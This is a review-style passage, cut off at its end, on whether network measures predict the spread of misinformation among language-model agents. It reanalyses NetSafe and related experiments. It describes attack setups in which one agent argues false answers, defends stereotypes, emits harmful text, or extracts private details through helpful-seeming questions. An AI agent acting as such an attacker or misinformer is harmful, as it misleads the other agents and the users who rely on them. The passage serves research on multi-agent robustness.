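# Network measures as predictors of how misinformation spreads among language-model agents

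## Networks of agents and the measures that describe them

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that receives messages, generates a response or action, and passes its output on. Developers often run these agents in groups. For example, one agent may plan a piece of software while others write and test it, several may debate a question before settling on a joint answer, or a thousand may post on a simulated social network. One agent's error can reach the others because each agent's answer depends on the messages it receives from them.

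How far a false claim spreads among language-model agents depends partly on the claim, the model, and which agents write to which. Engineers usually describe these connections with a structure label, such as chain, star, tree, hierarchy or complete graph (in which every agent writes to every other). Network science instead uses numerical measures computed from the links. Whether these measures predict the spread of misinformation better than the labels do is an open question, and answering it requires exact definitions of both the measures and spread.

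### How one agent's output reaches another

Each agent is a node in the network. A link runs from one agent to another when the first agent's output enters the second agent's context, the text that a model reads before it responds. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define links this way in *From Spark to Fire* and reconstruct them from message logs. These links have a direction, since a manager may send orders to a worker that never writes back. If every link runs both ways, the network is undirected, a simpler case that most standard formulas assume. The network can be represented as a table with one row and one column per agent, with a 1 where a link exists and a 0 elsewhere.

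Agents usually exchange messages in rounds. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), every agent first answers a question alone. In each later round, it answers again from a prompt consisting of the original question, its own last response, and its neighbours' answers and reasons from the previous round. An agent therefore receives a false claim with an argument that it can evaluate. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026), agents see only a social-media post and how many of the accounts they follow support it (m of k). They keep no memory and answer only yes or no to sharing the post. Both systems are mathematically networks of agents, but a link carries reasoning in *NetSafe* and only adds one to a count in the other study.

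### What counts as spread

Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without the claim in its context. Repetition alone, such as quoting the claim in order to reject it, does not count. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, distinguish four states: the claim has not reached an agent, has reached it but gone no further, is in active use, or has been explicitly corrected. Baumann and Starnini count the agents that share a post. Yu and colleagues count correct answers among the agents that are not attackers, so they measure spread as lost accuracy.

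These outcomes do not always occur together. On true-or-false questions, accuracy falls to about 50% if agents start guessing, even if none of them adopts a false claim. Agents can also share posts without believing them, especially in Baumann and Starnini's setup, where the model is prompted to act as a user trying to maximise engagement and the posts are political opinions, not false claims. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), which examines language models as stand-ins for people, treats belief in a false claim and willingness to share it as separate parts of susceptibility.

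Networks can also differ in how fast a claim spreads but not in how far. If agents never drop a claim and the rounds go on long enough, every agent in a connected network may end up holding it, whatever the network's shape. A measure could then predict the number of rounds very well, but there would be no variation in the final share for it to predict.

### Measures of a whole network

Most of the standard measures build on degree and distance, and the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes nearly all of them. An agent's degree, written k, is the number of other agents it is linked to. In a directed network, degree splits into in-degree, the number of agents it reads, and out-degree, the number that read it. Density is the share of possible links that are present. With n agents and L undirected links, it is L divided by n(n − 1)/2.

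The distance between two agents is the fewest links on any path from one to the other. The diameter is the largest distance in the network, and the mean distance is the average over all pairs, though definitions of the mean vary. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a widely used review, includes each node's zero distance to itself, which multiplies the mean by (n − 1)/(n + 1). The difference is negligible for large networks, but for six agents it lowers the mean by more than a quarter, so anyone comparing small agent networks across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

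Network efficiency is the average of 1/d over all pairs of nodes, where d is the distance between the two nodes. *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks*, which introduced the measure, assigns zero to pairs with no path between them, so efficiency can be calculated even for a disconnected network. Efficiency equals 1 in a complete graph.

Clustering is how often two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. One formula divides three times the number of triangles by the number of connected triples, where a connected triple is a node linked to two others. Another takes the share of each node's neighbour pairs that are linked and averages it over all nodes. The two formulas can give very different results. For a network of film actors who have appeared together, *The structure and function of complex networks* lists 0.20 by the first and 0.78 by the second.

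Degree heterogeneity is how unequal the agents' degrees are. A common measure is κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. It equals the expected degree of the agent at one end of a randomly chosen link. In a network with hubs (agents whose degree is far above average), κ is much larger than the mean degree because so many links lead to a hub.

The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. If a column of numbers lists each agent's chance of holding a claim, then while few agents hold it, one round of messages roughly multiplies that column by the table of links and by the chance that a single message succeeds. Over many rounds, the total grows by a steady average factor per round, which the spectral radius determines. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a claim starts to multiply when that factor outweighs the rate at which agents drop it. In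 an undirected network, the spectral radius is at least the mean degree, a fact Niu and colleagues use in their proofs, and at most the largest degree, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains. If every agent has degree k, it is exactly k.

The direction of links affects the spectral radius more than it affects the other measures. A chain in which each agent writes only to the next has a spectral radius of zero because no path returns to its start, but a false claim can still spread from the first agent to the last.

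### Measures of one agent's position

Centrality measures describe how well placed a single agent is. Degree is the simplest. Closeness is (n − 1) divided by the sum of an agent's distances to all the others, so it equals 1 for an agent linked to all of them. Betweenness counts the pairs of other agents whose shortest path runs through the agent, with a fractional count where a pair has several shortest paths. Eigenvector centrality gives each agent a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a link to a well-placed agent raises the score more than a link to an isolated one.

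An error's starting position can greatly affect how far it spreads within a network. Xie and colleagues planted the same kind of error in the hub and in an outer agent of two star-shaped systems, one built with the agent framework LangGraph and the other with CrewAI. The error infected 100% of agents in both systems when it started at the hub, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started at an outer agent. Structure labels such as "star" and whole-network measures such as density and diameter cannot account for this gap, because they are the same wherever the error starts.

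### Two hierarchies with five links each

Networks with the same label can differ greatly in degree and diameter. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies agents judging claims true or false, classes stars and hierarchies as centralized, and rings and complete graphs as distributed. These groupings seem reasonable, but a ring of six agents has degree 2 and diameter 3, while a complete graph of six has degree 5 and diameter 1.

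The word "hierarchy" is even less precise. With six agents, it can describe one manager with five workers, or a three-level tree whose root has two children, one with two children of its own and the other with one. Both designs have five undirected links.

| Measure | One manager, five workers | Three-level tree |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean degree | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Clustering | 0 | 0 |
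| Diameter | 2 | 4 |
| Mean distance | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Network efficiency | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| Degree heterogeneity κ | 3 | 2 |
| Spectral radius | 2.24 | 1.90 |

The designs have the same density, mean degree and clustering, so these three measures, like the label, cannot distinguish them.

The tree also shows why being at the top of the hierarchy is a poor guide to how central an agent is. The most central agent overall is the root's child that has two children of its own. It has degree 3 against the root's 2, lies on the paths between seven pairs of other agents against the root's six, and has an eigenvector score about 18% higher. The two tie on closeness.

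Even the name "star" does not reliably describe a network's structure. A hub linked to five outer agents, with no other links, has an efficiency of 0.667, but the six-agent "star" in *NetSafe* has an efficiency of 0.833, which requires at least ten undirected links.

### Simple and complex contagion

These measures can predict spread only when combined with an assumption about how agents respond to exposure. In a simple contagion, each exposure has an independent chance p of causing adoption. The chance that m exposures all fail is (1 − p)^m, so the chance of adoption is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Xie and colleagues build their model on this rule, treating each message from an agent that holds the error as a separate exposure.

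Clustering should slow a simple contagion, in which each exposure independently has probability p of making an agent adopt a claim. Two exposures produce an expected 2p new adopters if they reach different agents, but only 2p − p² if they reach the same agent, because the second has no effect when the first has already succeeded. Repeated exposures are common in a clustered network because an agent that has just adopted a claim often shares neighbours with the agent it got the claim from.

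In a complex contagion, an agent needs reinforcement from several contacts before it adopts. In the strictest version, an agent always adopts once the number of contacts exposing it reaches a threshold, and never before. If the threshold is two, an agent exposed by two contacts adopts, but two agents exposed by one contact each do not. Triangles provide repeated exposure, so clustering can help the contagion spread.

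*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) examines how often clustering helps a contagion spread. In its model, each exposure succeeds with probability p₁ below the threshold and with a higher probability p₂ once enough different contacts have adopted. With a threshold of two, concentrating two exposures on one agent produces more adoptions on average than spreading them over two agents if p₂ exceeds p₁/(1 − p₁). For p₁ = 0.2, p₂ only has to exceed 0.25, which makes clustering look easily worthwhile.

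However, the calculation covers only one step and ignores how many agents the claim reaches. When every agent has six contacts and three neighbouring agents start with the claim, they expose 14 others in the first step on the random network but only six on the clustered one. Wan and colleagues found in their simulations that clustered networks spread a behaviour to at least 5% more of the population in at most 22% of the range of p₁ and p₂ they examined. This advantage appeared only when p₂ was at least nearly twice p₁, a ratio that studies of human influence rarely find.

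Clustering can completely block a complex contagion. *Complex Contagions and hybrid phase transitions in unclustered and clustered random networks* (2015) gives an example in which each agent adopts only after all but one of its contacts have adopted. The first member of a triangle to adopt would need at least one of the other two members to have adopted already, so no member ever adopts. The effect of clustering also depends on mean degree. In *Clustering determines the dynamics of complex contagions in multiplex networks* (2016), clustering makes large cascades less likely when agents have few contacts on average and more likely when they have many.

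Which of the two hierarchies spreads a claim further depends on how agents respond to it. If the claim has one chance to cross each link and succeeds half the time, it reaches an average of 1.67 other agents in the manager-and-workers network and 1.42 in the tree, taken over the six possible starting agents. If an agent instead adopts the claim as soon as at least half of its contacts have, the averages are 0.83 and 1.83.

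The ranking therefore reverses, because a single worker cannot persuade a manager who has four other contacts, while in the tree a claim that starts at the bottom of the thinner branch spreads up to the root. Which hierarchy is safer depends on the response function, the probability that an agent adopts or shares a claim given how many contacts it has and how many of them have done so. Baumann and Starnini measured this function for one language model and found that it follows neither a fixed-number nor a fixed-fraction rule.

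### Regular, random and scale-free networks

Researchers can arrange a network of six agents by hand. They generate larger networks from a set of rules, which lets them change some measures while holding others constant.

In a regular network, every agent has the same degree. One way to build such a network is to place the agents on a ring and link each to its nearest neighbours on either side, which gives high clustering and long distances between agents. Randomly swapping the ends of links while keeping all degrees fixed gives a random regular network, with almost no clustering and short distances. Wan and colleagues compare these two types. Because the swap changes both distance and clustering, this comparison alone cannot show that clustering caused the result. They also tried networks that combine clustering with short distances.

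In an Erdős–Rényi random network, each pair of agents is linked with the same probability, independently of every other pair. Degrees vary, but most are close to the average. With 1,000 agents and a mean degree of 5, clustering is about 0.005, mean distance is about 4.3 and κ is about 6.

Scale-free networks have hubs. In the best-known model, by Barabási and Albert, agents join one at a time and are more likely to link to agents that already have many links. The share of agents with degree k then falls off as roughly k⁻³, slowly enough that a few agents have very high degrees. Baumann and Starnini used a version with 1,000 agents, in which most had three to five contacts and the largest hub had 155. The mean degree of such a network is therefore a poor description of almost all its agents.

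### What a useful measure has to do

A measure counts as a predictor if it forecasts spread on networks that were not used to choose it, and does so better than the structure label. Xie and colleagues fitted their contagion equation to four structures and matched the observed curves closely, but they estimated the chance of transmission separately for each structure, getting 0.92 for the layered chain and 0.37 for the decentralized network. If the table of links captured everything that structure contributes, one value should have fit both. The close match shows that the equation can describe these four curves, but not that it could predict the curve for a new structure.

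The problem is worse when there are few networks. Five networks can be ranked in 120 ways, so an irrelevant measure has a one-in-sixty chance of putting them in exactly the right order or exactly the reverse. Someone who tries ten unrelated measures has about a 15% chance that at least one does so by luck.

Bucur and Holme (2019), in *Beyond ranking nodes*, properly test network measures as predictors, though for the spread of disease rather than claims. They computed the exact expected outbreak size from every starting node in every connected network of six to ten nodes (112 networks at six nodes and 11.7 million at ten). They then trained statistical models on some of the cases and tested them on the rest. Single measures could mislead. For example, a closeness of 3/5 marked the most important node in one network and a middling one in another. Combinations of two or more measures did far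 better, explaining at least 91% of the variation even at the infection rates where prediction was hardest. The successful combinations typically paired a measure related to eigenvector centrality with one sensitive to the number of links. These results are encouraging, but the disease is a simple contagion, and language-model agents may not respond to claims that way.

Coarse architecture labels can also help predict how well a system of agents performs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) sorts agent systems into five broad architectures, such as centralized and decentralized, and combines the architecture with facts about the task and the model. Its predictive model picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. It predicted task performance, however, not the spread of false claims.

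A fair comparison of label and measure as predictors also requires the right set of networks. In an experiment with one chain, one star and one tree, each network has its own label, so the label fits the results perfectly and no measure can do better. Separating the two requires several networks that share a label but differ in the measure, or that share the measure but differ in label. Even then, the measures tend to change together. Niu and colleagues note that adding links in their experiment changed degree, path length and clustering at the same time.

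## Six agents in five arrangements: the NetSafe experiment

Yu and colleagues compared five network structures. Each network had six agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. One agent argued for a wrong answer to every question, while the other five tried to answer correctly. The score was those five agents' average accuracy in the last of ten rounds, over three runs.

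The experiment used three sets of questions: 153 statements to mark true or false, 127 multiple-choice questions of common sense, and 113 mathematical word problems. GPT-4o wrote the true-or-false statements and was told to write only correct ones, so the misinforming agent always had to argue that a true statement was false. A minor objection was sometimes enough to persuade a normal agent. In one published exchange about the statement that energy cannot be created or destroyed, one of two misinforming agents objects that it leaves out how energy changes form. A normal agent accepts the point in the fourth round and still answers "false" in the tenth.

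The table gives the final accuracy in per cent. The figure in brackets is the same structure's accuracy when all six agents were normal.

| Structure | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.18 (93.68) | 65.35 (65.75) | 83.72 (87.61) |
| Cycle | 78.17 (91.83) | 61.42 (64.30) | 83.89 (88.79) |
| Tree | 75.03 (92.59) | 57.48 (62.86) | 83.01 (87.61) |
| Star | 66.80 (92.92) | 53.54 (66.67) | 84.78 (89.38) |
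| Complete | 80.39 (93.46) | 58.27 (63.78) | 85.84 (89.38) |

Structure made a large difference on facts, where the chain finished 17 points above the star. On mathematics, all five structures finished within three points of each other, with the complete graph first. That order may well be noise, because Yu and colleagues give the variance between runs as about 10⁻³, which is a standard deviation of about three percentage points if they measured accuracy from 0 to 1.

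NetSafe concludes that more connected networks are more vulnerable to misinformation. The complete graph, which has every possible link, only partly fits this conclusion, because high connectivity seems to have protected its agents against one source of misinformation but not against two. With one misinforming agent, it ranked second on facts, third on common sense and first on mathematics. With two, its accuracy on facts fell to 58.50, close to the star's 57.03 and well below the chain's 81.37.

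The misinforming agents also stuck to their false answers less than their instructions suggest. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues report that these agents' accuracy on facts rose by an average of 36 percentage points in the second round and settled near 50% in the chain, cycle and star.

### What the labels leave out

The published figures for the "star" in this experiment exactly match a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring, not a plain star. Yu and colleagues list an efficiency of 0.833 and an eigenvector centrality of 0.544 for the hub (scaled so that the squares of the six agents' scores add up to one). In a plain star of six, the hub's centrality would be 0.707. They also tested a six-agent network with two centres, which they also labelled a "star", and it scored 81.18 on facts, 14 points above the one with a single centre.

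The centrality figures also show where the misinforming agent was placed. In a chain of six, an agent at the end has a centrality of 0.232 and one in the middle has 0.521. The published value for the chain is 0.232, so the misinforming agent was at the end. The values for the tree and the star match the root and the hub. The best-performing structure therefore had its misinforming agent in the least central position, and the worst-performing one had it in the most central. The main results cannot separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the agent's position.

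An appendix to the paper gives results for other placements of the misinforming agent. These runs apparently used the common-sense questions, since the scores for the original placements match those in the table above. Final accuracy rose from 65.35 to 67.50 when the agent moved from the end of the chain to the second place, from 57.48 to 58.03 when it moved from the root of the tree to the left child, and from 53.54 to 55.46 when it moved from the hub of the star to the ring.

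These changes are small, and the star remained the worst structure even with the misinforming agent on its ring, so the agent's position does not explain the star's poor result on common sense. The test is weak, though. The chain scored 67.50, higher than it did with no misinformation, so differences of about two points may mean nothing. There is no such comparison for facts, where the gaps between structures were largest.

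### Recomputing the correlations

Yu and colleagues also tested whether network measures could predict their results. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. The five structures make ten pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by ten. The cycle and the complete graph tie on centrality, so tau for that measure can only range from −0.9 to 0.9.

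The paper reports correlations between the misinforming agent's eigenvector centrality and final accuracy of −0.9 on facts, −0.9 on common sense and 0.1 on mathematics. Recomputing them from the published tables gives the same values. A measure that predicts harm should correlate negatively with accuracy, because lower accuracy means more harm. Yu and colleagues instead treat the negative values as a failure of the measure and conclude that only experiments can assess how safe a network is. On facts and common sense, however, every pair of arrangements that could be ranked came out in the expected order, with lower accuracy where the misinforming agent was more central.

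NetSafe proposes a measure of its own, the share of shortest paths that start at the misinforming agent or pass through it. The paper reports correlations of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.30 for this measure and presents it as better than the others because these values are positive. Recomputing them with the paper's formula gives −0.7, −0.5 and −0.3, so all three printed signs are wrong, as is the size of the middle value. The measure carries some information about harm, but less than centrality does on facts and common sense.

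The reversed sign may also have caused a contradiction in the preprint. Yu and colleagues cite this measure to support the claim that networks are safer when agents are closer to the attacker, but their abstract says that greater distance is safer. The later version drops both statements.

Several other measures can be computed for the same five networks, with the misinforming agent in its original place.

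| Measure | Chain | Cycle | Tree | Star | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 5 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Spectral radius | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 3.45 | 5.00 |
| Mean distance from misinforming agent | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centrality of misinforming agent | 0.232 | 0.408 | 0.512 | 0.544 | 0.408 |
| Average share of a normal agent's contacts that misinform | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
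| Final accuracy on facts | 84.18 | 78.17 | 75.03 | 66.80 | 80.39 |

These measures differ in how they rank the complete graph. The number of links and the spectral radius both rank it as the most dangerous network, while distance ties it with the star for last place. As a result, links and spectral radius have correlations of only −0.1 and −0.2 with accuracy on facts. Distance has a stronger correlation of 0.5, which is positive as expected, since more distance should mean less harm. Some direct evidence also supports distance. The sixth agent is next to the misinforming agent in the cycle but at the far end of the chain, and its accuracy was about ten points lower in the cycle.

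Centrality and the share of contacts work better for the complete graph because they are relative to the other agents. The misinforming agent reaches everyone in a complete graph, but so does every other agent. Each normal agent there hears from one misinforming agent and four normal ones, while an outer agent in the star hears from one misinforming agent and only two normal ones. However, the share of contacts ranks the tree second safest when it actually came fourth, and the measure's correlation with accuracy on facts is −0.5.

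Centrality's strong result here comes from only five networks, which Yu and colleagues chose for other reasons. An irrelevant measure can rank so few networks correctly by luck. The same result on common sense adds less evidence than it seems to, because that test used the same networks, model and position for the misinforming agent.

The three moved placements provide a small test of centrality on cases outside the original five, and it predicts them poorly. The second place in the chain and the left child in the tree are both more central than the original positions, so accuracy should have fallen, but it rose slightly. When all eight placements are included, centrality's correlation with accuracy on common sense weakens from −0.9 to −0.25. The correlation is −0.11 for the share of contacts and −0.46 for the spectral radius, which is the same wherever the misinforming agent sits. On these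 questions, the whole network seems to have mattered more than the position of the source, though all three differences behind this reversal are small enough to be noise.

The runs with two misinforming agents suggest the opposite. In the published transcripts, the two are the first and second agents. If the numbering runs down each network from the original position, the second agent is next to the first in every structure, and in the tree it is the child with two children of its own. The average share of a normal agent's contacts that misinform is then 0.13 in the chain, 0.25 in the cycle, 0.40 in the complete graph, 0.50 in the star and 0.63 in the tree. Final accuracy on mathematics falls in the same order, at 82.74, 79.65, 73.45, 73.23 and 68.14. On facts and common sense, the tree does better than its share predicts, and the other four structures keep the same order.

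Measures of exposure predict the spread of misinformation better than the number of links in some of these comparisons and worse in others. Determining which predicts better overall would require testing many more networks, with the misinforming agent placed in several positions in each.

### Larger networks, other models and other content

Yu and colleagues report that enlarging a network does little to make it safer and can make it less safe. Their introduction gives the star's accuracies on facts as 75.03, 74.88 and 71.1 as normal agents are added, but 75.03 is the tree's score in the main table. The star scored 66.80 with five normal agents, so its accuracy rose to 74.88 with seven and then fell to 71.1 with nine. A grid of nine agents scored 85.57 and a layered network of six scored 85.23, both slightly above the chain.

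The choice of model made a larger difference than any of this. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older, small model from Anthropic, accuracy on facts started between 76% and 79% and fell to 28.57% in the chain, 20.02% in the tree, 18.87% in the complete graph, 15.09% in the cycle and 9.43% in the star. Guessing would have given about 50%, so these agents had adopted the false answers rather than just become unsure. The chain still did best and the star worst, but the order of the other three changed.

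The choice of model also matters for content other than factual errors. Yu and colleagues ran a version in which one agent defended stereotypes, such as the claim that all men are terrible communicators, and the others had to judge whether they were true. With GPT-4o-mini, the normal agents rejected at least 99.8% of the stereotypes in every structure. They conclude that these systems are almost impervious to bias, but their appendix reports that with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell from about 96% to between 69% and 73% in the chain, tree and complete graph. Structure made little difference with either model.

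For harmful content, such as instructions for crimes, the published result comes from a single structure, a complete graph in which five agents running GPT-3.5-Turbo produced harmful text alongside one normal agent. On an automated toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the normal agent's messages scored 0.097 and the others averaged 0.920, so the harmful content clearly did not spread. But the normal agent's only task was to take part in a discussion. It had no harmful request of its own to answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether pressure from other agents would lead it to comply with one.

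More recent work also finds that models respond to bias very differently. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) gave networks of five agents a person's details and asked them to predict income, reoffending or readmission to hospital. It then replaced some agents' answers with a decision based only on the person's gender, along with a sexist justification. Agents running Qwen3-8B moved towards the biased answers. In chains and cycles, agents running Gemma 4 26B also changed many of their decisions, but mostly away from the biased answers. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), the risk of misuse also depended on the model. A star was the riskiest arrangement for one model and a mesh for another, while GPT-5.4 had a harmful-task rate of at most 3% in any arrangement.

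### When the chain is the weakest structure

The best evidence for structure labels comes from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They classed two existing agent systems as linear, two as flat and two as hierarchical. In each system, they made one agent produce errors, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting mistakes into its messages. They measured the quality of the team's final work on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, not the number of agents that believed something false.

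The hierarchical systems lost an average of 5.5 points out of 100, the flat ones 10.5 and the linear ones 23.7. The order was the same in all four combinations of model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o) and method of introducing errors. With Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical systems were again the most resilient, but inserted errors hurt the flat systems more than the linear ones.

However, the systems under these labels differed in more than how their agents were linked. They had between two and five agents, with different roles. Camel, one of the "flat" systems, has only two agents, so its network is also a two-way chain. The two hierarchical systems also behaved differently from each other. When every message from the faulty agent contained errors in a fifth of its lines, the debate system MAD lost 8.5 points on programming, while AgentVerse lost 23.2, the same as the linear system MetaGPT.

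Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchical systems' resilience to an agent at the top that sees several versions of an answer. This seems plausible, but the resilience then depends on that agent being reliable. Programming scores fell further when the faulty agent was the one giving instructions instead of the one carrying them out, from 29.3 to 25.3 in Camel and from 26.8 to 22.0 in MetaGPT.

They also built two networks of equal size for a cleaner comparison. On mathematics, a star with one leader and three workers scored 36% without faults and 30% or 28% with them, depending on the method. A complete graph of four agents fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. The star lost less here, though it had lost more in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, where the hub was the source of the misinformation. But the test had only 50 questions, so the star's advantage was only one question by one method and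 two by the other.

The reversal is larger for the chain, which Yu and colleagues found to be the safest structure on facts, whereas Huang and colleagues found linear systems to be the weakest. Chataigner and colleagues also found that chains and cycles were generally more affected than complete graphs. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's answer in a chain changed the second agent's decision in about 25% of cases, and replacing the second agent's answer changed the third's in 32%. In the complete graph, decisions changed little until four of the five agents had biased answers.

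Both experiments use a chain, but the two chains expose agents in very different ways. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the links run both ways and every agent first answers alone. The misinforming agent's only neighbour also hears from a normal agent, so the biased answer is half of what it receives from others, and it can compare both answers with its own earlier one. In the chain used by Chataigner and colleagues, each agent speaks once, after reading only the agent before it, so the biased answer is all that the next agent receives. The two chains have nearly the same number of links, so link count could not have predicted the difference.

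Their star has no ring, and position mattered a great deal in it. Replacing the hub's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' later decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents had almost no effect on the hub's final decision, while replacing all four changed about 13.5% of the hub's final decisions. This fits what Xie and colleagues found when they planted errors in star-shaped systems. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller effect of position, possibly because their star has a ring, which gives a misinforming outer agent three direct contacts instead of one.

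### Distance and the leakage of private details

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, varied where information started and where it had to arrive, although they studied leaks of private information rather than false claims. One agent held a document with details such as names, dates and addresses, and another tried to collect them by asking questions that seemed helpful. The researchers measured the share of details the second agent recovered within ten rounds. The networks had four to six agents and included a plain star and a star with a ring.

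Most of the differences between labels disappear when the results are sorted by distance. The table shows the percentage of details that leaked among six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over the placements tested at each distance.

| Structure | All placements | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.3 | 25.3 | – | – |
| Star with ring | 23.6 | 26.6 | 14.7 | – |
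| Plain star | 23.2 | 28.4 | 12.8 | – |
| Cycle | 17.0 | 29.5 | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 26.0 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 25.0 | 11.9 | 4.9 |

Over all placements, the complete graph leaked almost twice as much as the chain, but between direct neighbours they leaked the same amount. The chain seems safer mainly because more of its pairs are far apart, and at the greatest distance, five links, only 1.3% of the details got through. For this model, the arrangement's label adds very little to a prediction of leakage once the distance between the two agents is known.

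The pattern is weaker for other models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, average leakage in the six-agent chain fell from about 14% between neighbours to about 6% between agents five links apart. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini leaked only 2% to 6% on average with six agents, so the structures are hard to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues cite the experiment by Yu and colleagues as evidence that fully connected networks are particularly vulnerable. The experiment's data support this for leaks of private details, but with one misinforming agent, the complete graph was the second-safest structure on facts. The outcomes probably differ because nothing competes with a private detail. An agent can pass on an address without believing anything, and its neighbours have no other address to offer, so extra links only create shorter routes. A false answer competes with correct ones, and the links that carry it also carry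 objections from agents that know better.

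## Adding and removing links: density, thresholds and message budgets

Comparing only a chain with a complete graph cannot show how much the number of links matters, because the two also differ in distance and centrality. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the graphs in between, starting with a complete graph of six GPT-3.5 agents and removing links at random until only a chain remained. Each agent wrote only to agents later in a fixed order, so the complete graph had 15 one-way links and the chain had five.

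### Forcing one agent to err

The agents answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Shen and colleagues selected 500 questions that the group had answered correctly. They then changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong too.

They score each agent 1 if forcing its answer flips the final answer between right and wrong, and 0 if it does not. They call this score CAPE, for counterfactual agent propagation effect. The score for a whole network, TCTE, divides each agent's CAPE by the square root of its degree and averages the results:

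TCTE = (1/N) × Σ CAPEᵢ / √dᵢ

Here N is the number of agents and dᵢ is the degree of agent i. For errors, TCTE was highest in the complete graph and up to 19% lower in the chain.

The links also carried correct information. In a parallel experiment, Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the group had answered wrongly and gave one agent the correct answer. TCTE was lowest in the chain and 10.5% higher in the complete graph.

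Dividing by degree probably makes these percentages understate the effect of density. Every agent in the complete graph has degree 5, so each flip counts as 0.45. In the chain, a flip counts as 0.71 for the four middle agents and 1 for the two at the ends, or 0.80 on average. If the percentages are relative and every agent is equally likely to flip the answer, an error flipped it about 2.2 times as often in the complete graph as in the chain, and a correct answer did so about 2.0 times as often. Under these assumptions, removing links blocks errors and corrections almost equally.

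The division also makes TCTE a poor outcome for testing degree as a predictor, since degree is already part of the score.

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU peaked between the two extremes, so they recommend moderate sparsity. Their later tests with GPT-4o support this only weakly. A random network averaged 85.3% over six sets of questions, compared with 84.5% for the chain, 83.4% for the tree and 82.2% for the complete graph. The random network came first on three sets, and the other three networks each came first on one. On MMLU, the random network scored 84.31% and the chain 83.01%, which match 129 and 127 correct answers out of 153, a difference of two questions.

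The chain's resistance to errors also disappeared in another of their tests. When they inserted an adversarial prompt into one agent, the chain and the tree were among the worst affected, with accuracy falling by up to 11.8%. One possible reason is that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain passes on its own error and also blocks the correct answers of the agents before it, which have no other route to the end.

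More specifically, they advise giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few. They trained a program to choose a network for each question on this principle, and it averaged 91.4% on the six sets. Two networks with the same density can give the links to different agents, so density alone could not identify the better one.

### When a claim starts to multiply

Niu and colleagues study density theoretically, using a formula for whether a newly introduced false claim will grow or die out. In their model, each agent is unexposed, exposed, spreading or corrected. An unexposed agent becomes corrected if it checks the claim in advance, and an exposed agent becomes corrected if it rejects the claim before passing it on. Spreading agents continue until they correct themselves, and corrected agents become unexposed again if they lose the evidence against the claim.

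The formula comes from counting how many new spreaders one spreader produces while almost every other agent is still unexposed. Two quantities determine this number for each link:

- The exposure per link, t, is the average number of times a spreader exposes one neighbour before correcting itself. If it sends the claim at rate T and corrects itself at rate γ, then t = T/γ.
- The chance of adoption, q, is the chance that an exposure produces a new spreader. It is the share of agents without a correction already in place, multiplied by the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim before rejecting it. With adoption at rate σ and rejection at rate ν, that second chance is σ/(σ + ν).

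A spreader with k neighbours therefore produces an average of q × t × k new spreaders. If agents have different degrees, each generation of spreaders comes from multiplying the previous one by q × t and by the table of links, so the spectral radius, ρ, takes the place of k. The growth factor is therefore

R = q × t × ρ

The claim dies out if R is below 1 and initially grows if R is above 1. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* derives the same condition for disease, where the infection rate divided by the recovery rate must stay below 1/ρ to prevent an epidemic.

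According to this formula, networks with the same density can differ in risk. For example, if q × t is 0.5 in the two five-link hierarchies compared earlier, R is 1.12 for the manager with five workers and 0.95 for the three-level tree.

However, the threshold is only approximate in such sparse networks, because R also includes messages sent back to the agent that the claim came from. In a long cycle where q × t is 0.6, for example, R is 1.2, which predicts growth. But one of each new spreader's two neighbours has just sent it the claim. If agents rarely forget corrections, each new spreader therefore passes the claim to at most 0.6 new agents on average, and the claim dies out. The error shrinks as degree rises, since the sender is only one of 16 neighbours when every agent has 16.

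A threshold is also of little use if agents hardly ever drop a claim. Xie and colleagues estimated that agents dropped the error at a rate of at most 0.025 per round, while the chance of transmission per link was at least 0.37. Any network with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, so at these rates every such network would be far above the threshold. The formula would predict growth in all of them, and only the predicted speed would differ.

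### The conflict between accuracy and containment

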